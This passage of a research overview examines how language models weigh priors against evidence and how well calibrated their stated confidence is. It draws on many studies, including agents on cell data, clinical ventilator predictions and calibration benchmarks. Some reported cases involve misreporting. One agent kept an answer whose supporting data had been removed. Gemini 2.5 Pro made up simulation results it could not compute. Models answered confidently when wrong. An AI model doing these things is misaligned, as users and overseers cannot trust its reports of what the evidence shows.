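where x is the balance of the evidence, δ is the balance at which the model is neutral, and k is how steeply its judgment responds. A biased model can have a δ far from zero and still respond strongly to each new item.

### Three unknowns and two coefficients

The regression describes the reports, and a report depends on both the belief and how the model expresses it. Suppose the belief gives the prior a weight of β and the evidence a weight of α, and the model then multiplies the log-odds of its belief by k when it reports. The regression will find coefficients of kβ and kα. That leaves three unknowns and only two numbers to find them from. Coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4 fit all of these models, among many others:

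| Weight on the prior | Weight on the evidence | Report factor k | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | The belief underweights both, especially the evidence |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | The belief underweights the evidence, and the report is compressed |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | The belief counts the prior twice, and the report is compressed |

Counting the prior twice is an easy mistake. One formula in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) counts it twice because it applies one weight to the prior and another to a posterior that already includes the prior. When both weights are 1, the prior gets a total weight of 2 and the evidence gets a weight of 1.

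The ratio of the coefficients is still informative, because k cancels out of it. In all three models the evidence gets half as much weight as the prior, and compressing the report could not have caused that. So if the equation fits, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4 prove that the model weighs something wrongly, but they don't show whether it gives the evidence too little weight or the prior too much. Shavit makes the same point about conservatism in people.

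It is harder to tell which failure occurred when the coefficients on the prior and the evidence are equal. If both are 0.5, the model may hold the correct belief but compress it when reporting, or it may accurately report a belief that underweights both the prior and the evidence. The second explanation is plausible because people sometimes underweight both, according to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*.

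To find k, the tester needs a measure of the belief that does not depend on the stated number, such as a probe, repeated samples or the model's decisions. Some decisions cannot reveal k, though. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave models a task that Grether had helped to develop. A random draw picks one of two cages with different mixtures of balls. The model learns the odds of each cage, sees a few balls from the chosen one and has to say which cage they came from. This choice depends only on whether the model's belief is above or below 50%, and halving the log-odds never moves a belief across 50%. The choice can therefore reveal the ratio of the weights but not k. A bet worth taking only if the probability is above 90% is more useful, because a model that believes 95% should take it even if it reports 81%.

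The models' written reasoning also helped Mu and colleagues see where the errors came from. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, while GPT-4 usually chose the right formula but made mistakes in the algebra. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was close to perfect.

Known outcomes can show how much weight each input deserved. Suppose a hospital's records give one group of patients a 10% risk of illness and another a 90% risk, but 15% and 85% of them turn out to be ill. The recorded risks are too extreme, and a weight of about 0.8 on the prior would be correct. Outcomes can also show whether relabelling the model's reports would make them accurate, which may be all a user needs, but they can't show whether a wrong report matches the model's belief.

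Asking for more than a single probability also helps show which error someone made. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, had people guess the percentage of red balls in an urn and report how likely they thought each percentage was. Suppose someone's prior is a bell-shaped distribution centred on 50% (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5), and 8 of the next 10 balls are red. The correct estimate is 65%. Someone who gives the new balls double weight will estimate 70%, as will someone who weighs the balls correctly but gives the prior a weight of only 0.375. Their full distributions distinguish them, because the person who overweights the balls is more certain, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points against 11 for the other.

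The diagnosis also depends on which errors the analysis allows for. When Gonzalez-Fernandez allowed only for misweighted priors and misweighted evidence, people on average appeared to overweight the evidence and neglect the prior. Once the analysis allowed for other biases, such as reading too much into streaks, people on average no longer appeared to overweight the evidence. Someone testing a language model could make the same mistake by leaving out, for example, the effect of where the evidence appears in the prompt.

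### Getting the inputs right

The regression needs a prior and a likelihood ratio for each case. Using the model's own stated prior can produce the wrong diagnosis. If a model halves the log-odds of everything it reports, its stated prior is halved too. Its stated posterior then equals its stated prior plus half the evidence, so the regression gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5, and the model appears to underweight the evidence even though it only compresses its reports.

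Random error in stated priors is another problem because it biases the coefficient on the prior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* handles this by using the true prior, which the experimenters set, as an instrumental variable. This isolates the part of the stated prior that is not noise.

Stated likelihoods can be worse. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 96% of those from a Claude model were infinite, which makes the logarithm useless. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model asked directly for a log likelihood ratio gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign. The model did better when it gave two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how typical the evidence would be if the claim were true and one for how typical it would be if the claim were false. The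 safest approach is to write cases in which the prior and the strength of the evidence are known, as with the test for a disease.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

For most real evidence nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. One can still ask whether a model's beliefs fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare each change in a model's belief with the change that its own probabilities imply:

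expected update = ln(P(evidence | claim 1) / P(evidence | claim 2))

observed update = ln(posterior odds of claim 1 against claim 2) − ln(prior odds)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation, over many cases, between how far a model's beliefs move and how far they should move under Bayes' rule. In one case, the claims are that a person's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the person prefers "social observers". The researchers measured the probability of each name before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence after each name, all in separate runs of the model.

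They tested base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) of up to 14 billion parameters on 6,460 such comparisons. Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the BCC and the logarithm of model size. Within the Llama 3 family, the BCC rose from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion.

A correlation doesn't measure scale, though. A model that made every update a tenth of the right size would still have a perfect BCC of 1. The models in this study did under-react. The slope of observed on expected updates, which should be 1, was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models that Imran and colleagues tabulate. In the GPT-2 family, the BCC rose from 0.48 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest, while the slope fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. Someone who saw only the BCC would think the larger model was better in every respect.

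The slopes probably overstate the problem. A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so scatter alone lowers it. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, a slope of 0.48 and a BCC of 0.74 mean that observed updates varied about 65% as much as expected ones. Imran and colleagues also found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable text, so part of the shortfall may come from how token probabilities behave.

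Another limitation of the BCC is that the expected update comes from the model itself. A model that wrongly associated social observers with a preference for Shakespeare could get a perfect score if its beliefs moved in the same wrong direction.

### The change correlation

Li and colleagues use an external standard instead, the model's success rate in each evidence state. Their change correlation compares changes in confidence with changes in that rate:

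ρ_Δ = correlation of (c_t − c_s) with (p_t − p_s)

Here c is the confidence, p is the success rate, and state t has more evidence than state s. Before any training for the task, the four models had change correlations between 0.25 and 0.45 on the three datasets, and the larger models did not clearly do better.

This measure ignores scale as well. If confidence rose by 1 point for every 20-point rise in the success rate, the correlation would still be 1. For the newborn with Hirschsprung disease, the model's confidence hardly moved, but the change correlation calculated from the rounded figures is still about 0.4.

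Confidence can also correlate positively with success when it follows the amount of evidence rather than its content, since more evidence usually makes success more likely. Li and colleagues found this pattern on questions that require three facts in sequence. When one model was given the paragraphs for the first two facts but not the last, its confidence was 71% and its success rate was 6%.

Relabelling a model's confidence values can also change the score. Li and colleagues passed one model's confidence values through a fixed curve that preserved their order. The change correlation on one medical dataset rose from 0.37 to 0.51 because the curve stretched some parts of the scale more than others, although this could not have improved the model's use of evidence. A low change correlation can therefore come partly from the way the model expresses its confidence.

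### The Martingale Score

The third measure needs neither a likelihood ratio nor a correct answer. It relies on the principle that a rational agent can't expect new evidence to raise or lower its belief on average. If it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident. In the patient example, 18% of patients will end up at 50% and 82% at about 1.2%, and the weighted average is 10%, the same as the prior. A quantity whose expected next value is its current value is called a martingale.

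He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by regressing the change in belief on the prior:

posterior − prior = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the average change in a belief that starts at 80% is 5 percentage points higher than in one that starts at 30%.

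The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of task: forecasting events, judging opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.04 for forecasting, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for paper reviews. These scores are per step, so the effect could build up over a long chain of reasoning.

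Telling the models to think critically made little difference, with an average score of 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no instruction. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. In forecasting, higher scores went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that entrenchment makes forecasts less accurate. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

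A model that never changes its belief has a perfect Martingale Score, because the change is always zero, so the prior can't predict it. The constant model in the patient example would pass, and a model whose every update was half the right size in percentage points would pass too, because its updates would still average out to zero.

The score also mixes the two failures. The table shows what would happen if all the patients took the same test, but half came from a clinic where 10% are ill and half from one where 90% are. The correlation is between the actual and correct changes in log-odds.

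| Model | Coefficients (prior, evidence) | Correlation of updates | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the test | 1, 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Gives the test half its weight | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Halves the log-odds of all its reports | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Doubles the log-odds of all its reports | 2, 2 | 1 | −0.16 |

The model that halves its log-odds weighs the test perfectly, yet it has by far the highest entrenchment score. For patients from the first clinic, it reports 25% before the test and an average of 17% after it. Because He and colleagues measured beliefs from the models' wording, cautious wording could account for some of the entrenchment they found.

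Random error in the measured beliefs has the opposite effect. If a rating of the prior happens to be too high, the change that follows will look too low. For a perfectly rational agent, this gives a slope of

−(variance of the error) / (variance of the true priors + variance of the error)

If true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the ratings have an error of 10 points, the score is −0.2. Rating errors like these would have hidden some entrenchment in He and colleagues' results if the errors at successive steps were unrelated.

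Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for this error and found the reverse of entrenchment. They had five leading models plan rounds of experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science, with real data after each round. The corrected scores were negative in every round, which means the models over-reacted to new data. Overstated confidence can also produce a negative score, as the last row of the table shows, so the researchers inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose as a second check. These agreed well with the beliefs in the written reasoning, which makes it less likely that the models only misreported their beliefs.

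The two studies probably disagree because He and colleagues mostly measured how beliefs drift as a model reasons without new outside evidence, while the later study gave models new results in each round. Positive Martingale Scores are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its input. A model can drift towards its initial belief when it has nothing new to consider and still react too strongly to new data.

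Repetition alone can shift a model's probabilities. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one sequence in *From Drift to Coherence*. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, though it had received no new information about the question.

### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating bad priors from bad updates in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling the base models what percentage of the time a coin landed on heads hardly helped, and most still gave heads 60% to 80%. Showing them actual flips worked much better. Three flips noticeably improved their estimates, though even 100 did not completely remove the error.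 A model could therefore respond to example flips even when it ignored a statement of the coin's bias.

The researchers then changed the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. To describe how the models followed the change, the researchers kept running counts of heads and tails and multiplied both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin that never changes, and a lower γ gives older flips less weight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models updated in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error came from the models' priors.

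The fitted values suggest a less favourable reading. In the long run, the faded counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) flips. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a γ of 0.88, so it behaved as if it remembered about eight flips. The version trained to follow instructions had a γ of 0.47, or a memory of about two flips. Some forgetting makes sense when the coin changes, but a model that remembers only two flips can't learn much about any coin. In Grether's terms, the instruction-trained version gives each new flip full weight and its prior belief less than half.

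### What reasoning and tools changed

Those models answered without any reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, an October 2026 study from the University of Oxford, tested how much models benefit from reasoning and computer code. It first measured how inconsistent their probabilities were by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, someone can sell it a bet on each for $1.10 in total. Only one bet will pay out $1, so the model loses 10 cents. Across separate conversations, such bets were possible in more than half of 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. A tester comparing a prior with a posterior should therefore take both from the same conversation, or at least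 measure how much answers vary between conversations.

The main tests were a game of 20 Questions about animals and an invented science called ProteinWorld. In ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a protein from eight made-up classes by choosing among six experiments. The prompt states the prior and how probable each result is for each class, so the correct posterior p is known. The researchers compared it with the model's answer q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

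divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Unlike a correlation, this measure detects when all of a model's updates are too small. But it doesn't show the direction of an error. If the correct probability is 50%, a model that ignores the test and reports 10% gets the same score as one that overstates and reports 90%.

Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged widely from the correct answer after a few experiments. They ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent would. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, where the researchers judged the updates against the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was.

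A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the results or used crude approximations. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell almost to zero.

This is strong evidence that current models can calculate how far a belief should move when someone tells them how strong the evidence is. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so from a news report or a patient's story, where they have to judge that strength themselves. If they misjudge the likelihood ratio, using code for the calculation won't help much.

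### A procedure for one wrong number

A tester who finds a single wrong probability, such as the 29% above, can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. Calculate the correct probability from a prior and a likelihood ratio that don't come from the model. Ask the model several times to see how much its answer varies by chance.
2. Reverse the evidence and leave everything else alone. If the report doesn't change, look at repeated samples or decisions before concluding that the model ignored the evidence, because its belief may have changed without affecting the stated number.
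3. If the report does change, vary the prior and the evidence independently and fit Grether's regression, using the true priors. Include plenty of cases where the correct answer is far from 50%.
4. Compare the coefficients. If they differ clearly from each other, the model weighs the prior or the evidence wrongly. If they are equal but not 1, it may be misreporting a correct belief, or it may misweight both by the same factor.
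5. Offer the model bets at several odds, or use a probe. If it acts on 50% but reports 29%, the fault is in the report. If it acts on 29%, the fault is in the belief.
6. If nobody knows the correct prior or likelihood ratio, collect the outcomes of many cases with the same stated probability and sort them by their evidence. If the frequencies differ between the groups, the model's reports don't make full use of that evidence. If the frequencies are the same in every group but differ from the stated probability, relabelling that probability would correct it.

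## How do current models fare on each?

Current models show both failures on realistic tasks, but the severity varies by task. They often ignore evidence when they already know a plausible answer, and they can overreact to new experimental results when asked to judge them. Their stated confidence can be almost exactly right on one task and 50 points too high on another. Few studies measure both failures in the same models.

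### Withdrawn and reversed evidence

The most direct evidence on the first failure comes from an October 2026 study in which Zhang and Li edited the data behind 18 questions about individual cells. A simple statistic could settle each question, such as which type of cell uses a given gene most. The agents answering the questions ran on five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and could write and run code but not search the web. Irrelevant edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agents on unedited data did, so when other edits changed answers more often, the agents were responding to the evidence.

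When the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, the agents built on Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit for that answer. In 35% of these runs, the agent reported that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs it gave the original answer anyway. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from its dataset and still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

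The agents often kept the original answer by ruling out the other options or relying on memory. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the credit fell by more than half.

Process of elimination cannot justify keeping the original answer after the evidence has been reversed. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, the agents never mentioned a conflict with well-known biology, which could have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the data. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed them only 67% of the time.

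The agents' prior knowledge probably explains much of this. The Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly without the data and 95% with it. Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten tasks with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents also followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data, but they often relied on what they already knew about the genes.

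More capable models were not better at following the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of the five models on the original data, at 87%, but it followed 72% of the reversals, compared with 59% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also answered the fewest questions correctly without data, so it had less prior knowledge to rely on. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the models firmly.

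### Results that agents gather but do not use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for the same failure in what agents wrote as they worked. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

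Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the records of these runs. It marked what each step did, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or updating a belief, and then marked which steps drew on which others. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief. It revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26% of the records.

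Labels like these are weaker evidence than edits. They cover only what the agent wrote, so an agent that considered a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it. A result that confirms a hypothesis may also not require a visible revision. The labeller was itself one of the models tested, so when labelling it may have missed the same things it missed as an agent.

Differences between tasks suggest that many of the unused results did no harm. Unused results were most common, at 82%, in routine workflows such as setting up a simulation, where the agents performed best. They were less common, at 60%, in tasks that required choosing between hypotheses, but they probably mattered more there. On the broadest versions of two of those tasks, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60%.

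An agent can also fail to use evidence because it never finds it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents to the relevant ones lowered every model's accuracy, by 4 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, notes that a wrong answer does not show whether the agent missed the right passage, misread it or combined the facts badly. An audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on its automatic grader.

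### Patients whose condition changes

In medicine, evidence often arrives after a model has given an assessment. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They used the records of 2,000 patients, half of whom went on to need one. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and they repeated the comparison on real records with seven other models of up to 32 billion parameters.

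The first experiment kept Qwen3-8B's earlier assessment fixed and edited the patients' breathing measurements. The table gives the average change in the model's estimate, in percentage points.

| Size of the edit | Patient gets worse | Patient improves |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Neutral information did not change the estimates at all, so the model passed a basic test of both responsiveness and invariance. It reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news, partly because its estimates had more room to rise than to fall. For moderate and strong edits, the difference remained after correcting for this.

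The next test kept the measurements the same and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. Some effect would be reasonable if the earlier estimate contained useful information, but these estimates were invented. When the prompt instead included the model's own earlier estimate, the new estimate became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%.

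Although Qwen3-8B's predictions moved in the right direction when the records were edited, it was bad at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. Its AUROC on the real records was 0.545, barely better than chance, and its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. Matching the two groups of patients by age, sex and care unit made the task harder. Still, the result shows that a model can respond to the right measurements without giving them the right weight.

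Models can also fail to lower their confidence when information is missing, as in Li and colleagues' case of the newborn with Hirschsprung disease.

### Shrinking updates in long games

Current models can calculate almost exact probabilities when the prompt states how strong the evidence is, as the Oxford study of ProteinWorld found. They do worse when they have to keep track of evidence over many turns. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game with hidden information. In one, the model repeatedly played the same two-option game against an opponent whose strategy it had to work out. The others were a poker variant and The Chameleon, in which players try to spot the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

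The researchers asked the models what they believed about the hidden facts and also trained probes to read the same facts from the models' activations. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. The probes were probably reading answers the models had worked out internally, rather than inferring the answers themselves. When Sobotka and colleagues trained similar predictors directly on the information in the prompt, the predictors stayed near chance on the harder questions.

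The internal estimates became less consistent with Bayes' rule as the repeated games went on. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. The correlation between actual and correct updates (the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient) also fell by more than half by round 10, which accounts for some of the apparent under-reaction. The prompts were still short then, so running out of context did not cause the decline.

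The models also failed to act on their internal estimates. In about 95% of the repeated games, a player who acted on those estimates would have earned more than the model did. This is a problem for testers who infer beliefs from decisions, because a model can decide poorly even when its belief is accurate.

### Updating too much

Models also make the opposite error. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example, that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, they gave a model up to 16 results from related experiments and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. On average, every model they tested raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed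 it little after inconclusive ones.

The updates were too large, however. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. Regressing the justified change on the model's change should give a slope of 1, and a lower slope means the model overreacts. For the open model Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, the slope was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did better but still overreacted. Akke and colleagues also found overreaction when models planned experiments. Igoe and colleagues used stated probabilities, so a model that updated correctly but exaggerated the change in its reports would also seem to overreact.

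*Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* describes tests in which models answered factual questions with either correct or misleading text in the prompt. Correct text raised both accuracy and confidence, while misleading text often led to confident wrong answers. In these cases the models relied on the misleading text rather than ignoring it, and their high confidence gave users no warning.

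Long conversations can also change a model's opinions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) asked models to take a side on moral dilemmas and safety questions, then asked again after a ten-round debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its answer on 55% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 25%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 instead of debating it, factual information changed 73% of its answers and appeals to the views of prominent people changed 64%. This suggests that GPT-5 didn't distinguish well between strong and weak arguments.

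Reading had smaller effects. After reading political writing of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its position on 27% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions after doing its own web research, so random variation can explain little of the effect of reading. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so a changed opinion is not necessarily an error. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more stable.

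### Calibration of frontier models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' recent reports. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), GPT-4's report was the last for a major model to include calibration curves. The evidence on calibration therefore comes from outside researchers.

*ConfidenceBench* asks 200 private multiple-choice questions. They cover physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, specific words in well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the most accurate model, answering 83% of questions correctly. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types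 of question.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Scoring worse than this doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that was right 70% of the time could score 0.21. But a calibrated model can never score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that it is miscalibrated.

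Frontier models can be far more overconfident about problems at the edge of their ability. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87. The model had given these an average chance of 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). The researchers checked its proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

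| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model was overconfident in every row, with an ECE of 0.51. Its forecasts still partly separated the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. Almost all of its error came from the overall level of its forecasts. Subtracting 51 points from each one, with a minimum of zero, would have reduced its Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.09. The request may have inflated the forecasts, since the model had to find 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success. Khaitan and colleagues also note that some of the problems had similar solutions, so the nine successes are less informative than nine on unrelated problems would be.

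On easy tasks, the same family of models can look almost perfectly calibrated. When Sánchez gave models questions about charts, GPT-5.6-Sol reported 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was just as accurate but reported only 89% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 98% confidence but was right 84% of the time. These are averages over 102 answers per model, so they do not show whether each model was less confident when it was wrong.

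GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 gave probabilities that were too low on the biological hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues used. Both models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50%. The probabilities may be too low partly because the benchmark's designers made half of the hypotheses true. The original data were not balanced in this way, so a model with a realistic idea of how often such hypotheses hold would start too low. Telling the models to start at 50% improved their calibration only modestly and worsened their rankings.

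### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. The table gives rates from autumn 2026. The rates for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon come from the benchmark's results page. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the other two rates come from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

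| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of only 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, but its hallucination rate may be around 57%. This estimate assumes that the net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which would mean that Fable 5.2 gets about 12 wrong and leaves about 9 unanswered or partly answered.

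Guessing is related to calibration because a model needs to know when it is likely to be wrong to decline at the right times. But its hallucination rate also depends on how sure it has to be before it answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on 20. If it answers whenever its chance is above half, it gets 63 right and 17 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 17/37, or 46%. If the same model, with the same beliefs and calibration, answers only when it is 90% sure, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50, and the rate falls to 5/55, or 9%.

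If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, the first policy is better, because any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right is worth giving. In medicine, the second might be better. A guess can also be honest if the model says it is only 10% sure, but the hallucination rate still counts a wrong guess as an error. Astra's 59% therefore shows that it often answers when it should not, or at least when it is wrong, but it doesn't show how confident Astra is in those answers.

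### Similar accuracy, very different confidence

In October 2026, Bailo's *System Switch* tested small models that choose from a list of options in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. The models chose the next action in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. Bailo counted a choice as right if it matched that of a rule-based program. Five models with no training on the game were right on 54% to 60% of 600 questions, but the quality of their confidence differed greatly.

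| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC within one type of situation | AUROC with options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | 54% | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

A model's calibration did not predict how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Clef-Flash had the best ECE but only the third-best AUROC, while the typed-decisions version of Laya had the worst ECE and the second-best AUROC. The two most accurate models had the lowest AUROCs, though that pattern depended on the order of the options. When Bailo shuffled the options, the AUROCs of these five models ranged only from 0.52 to 0.72.

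The base version of Laya had the highest AUROC because it was confident about fights, where it was almost always right, and unsure about when to leave the level, where it was always wrong. Within a single type of situation, its confidence was no better than chance at picking out its mistakes. Such confidence can still be useful, since models with higher overall AUROCs gained more when Bailo passed each model's least confident decisions to a slower model that could reason.

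### Which combinations appear in real models?

Current models can respond to evidence and still give poor probabilities. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did so on the biological hypotheses, though they are not pure examples because their updates were also too large. In the strategic games, the open models' internal estimates were better than the ones they reported, at least early on, before their updating deteriorated. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could rank conjectures to some extent but greatly overstated its chances. In Doom, among models of similar accuracy, better calibration did not always accompany better discrimination.

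The reverse combination, a well-calibrated model that ignores its evidence, is much less well documented in real models. The clearest examples are artificial, such as the constant model, the Foster–Vohra forecaster and the estimators that Xia and colleagues simulated. Their P(IK) probe was fairly well calibrated on real models, but it ignored the answer rather than the evidence in the prompt.

The agents that Zhang and Li tested may come close. Sonnet 5 got every question right on the original data, so if it had always reported nearly 100% confidence, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated there. When the data were reversed, it followed the new evidence only about half the time. But the agents' beliefs may have changed more than their answers did. They claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared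 with 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence.

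## Does repairing one failure repair the other?

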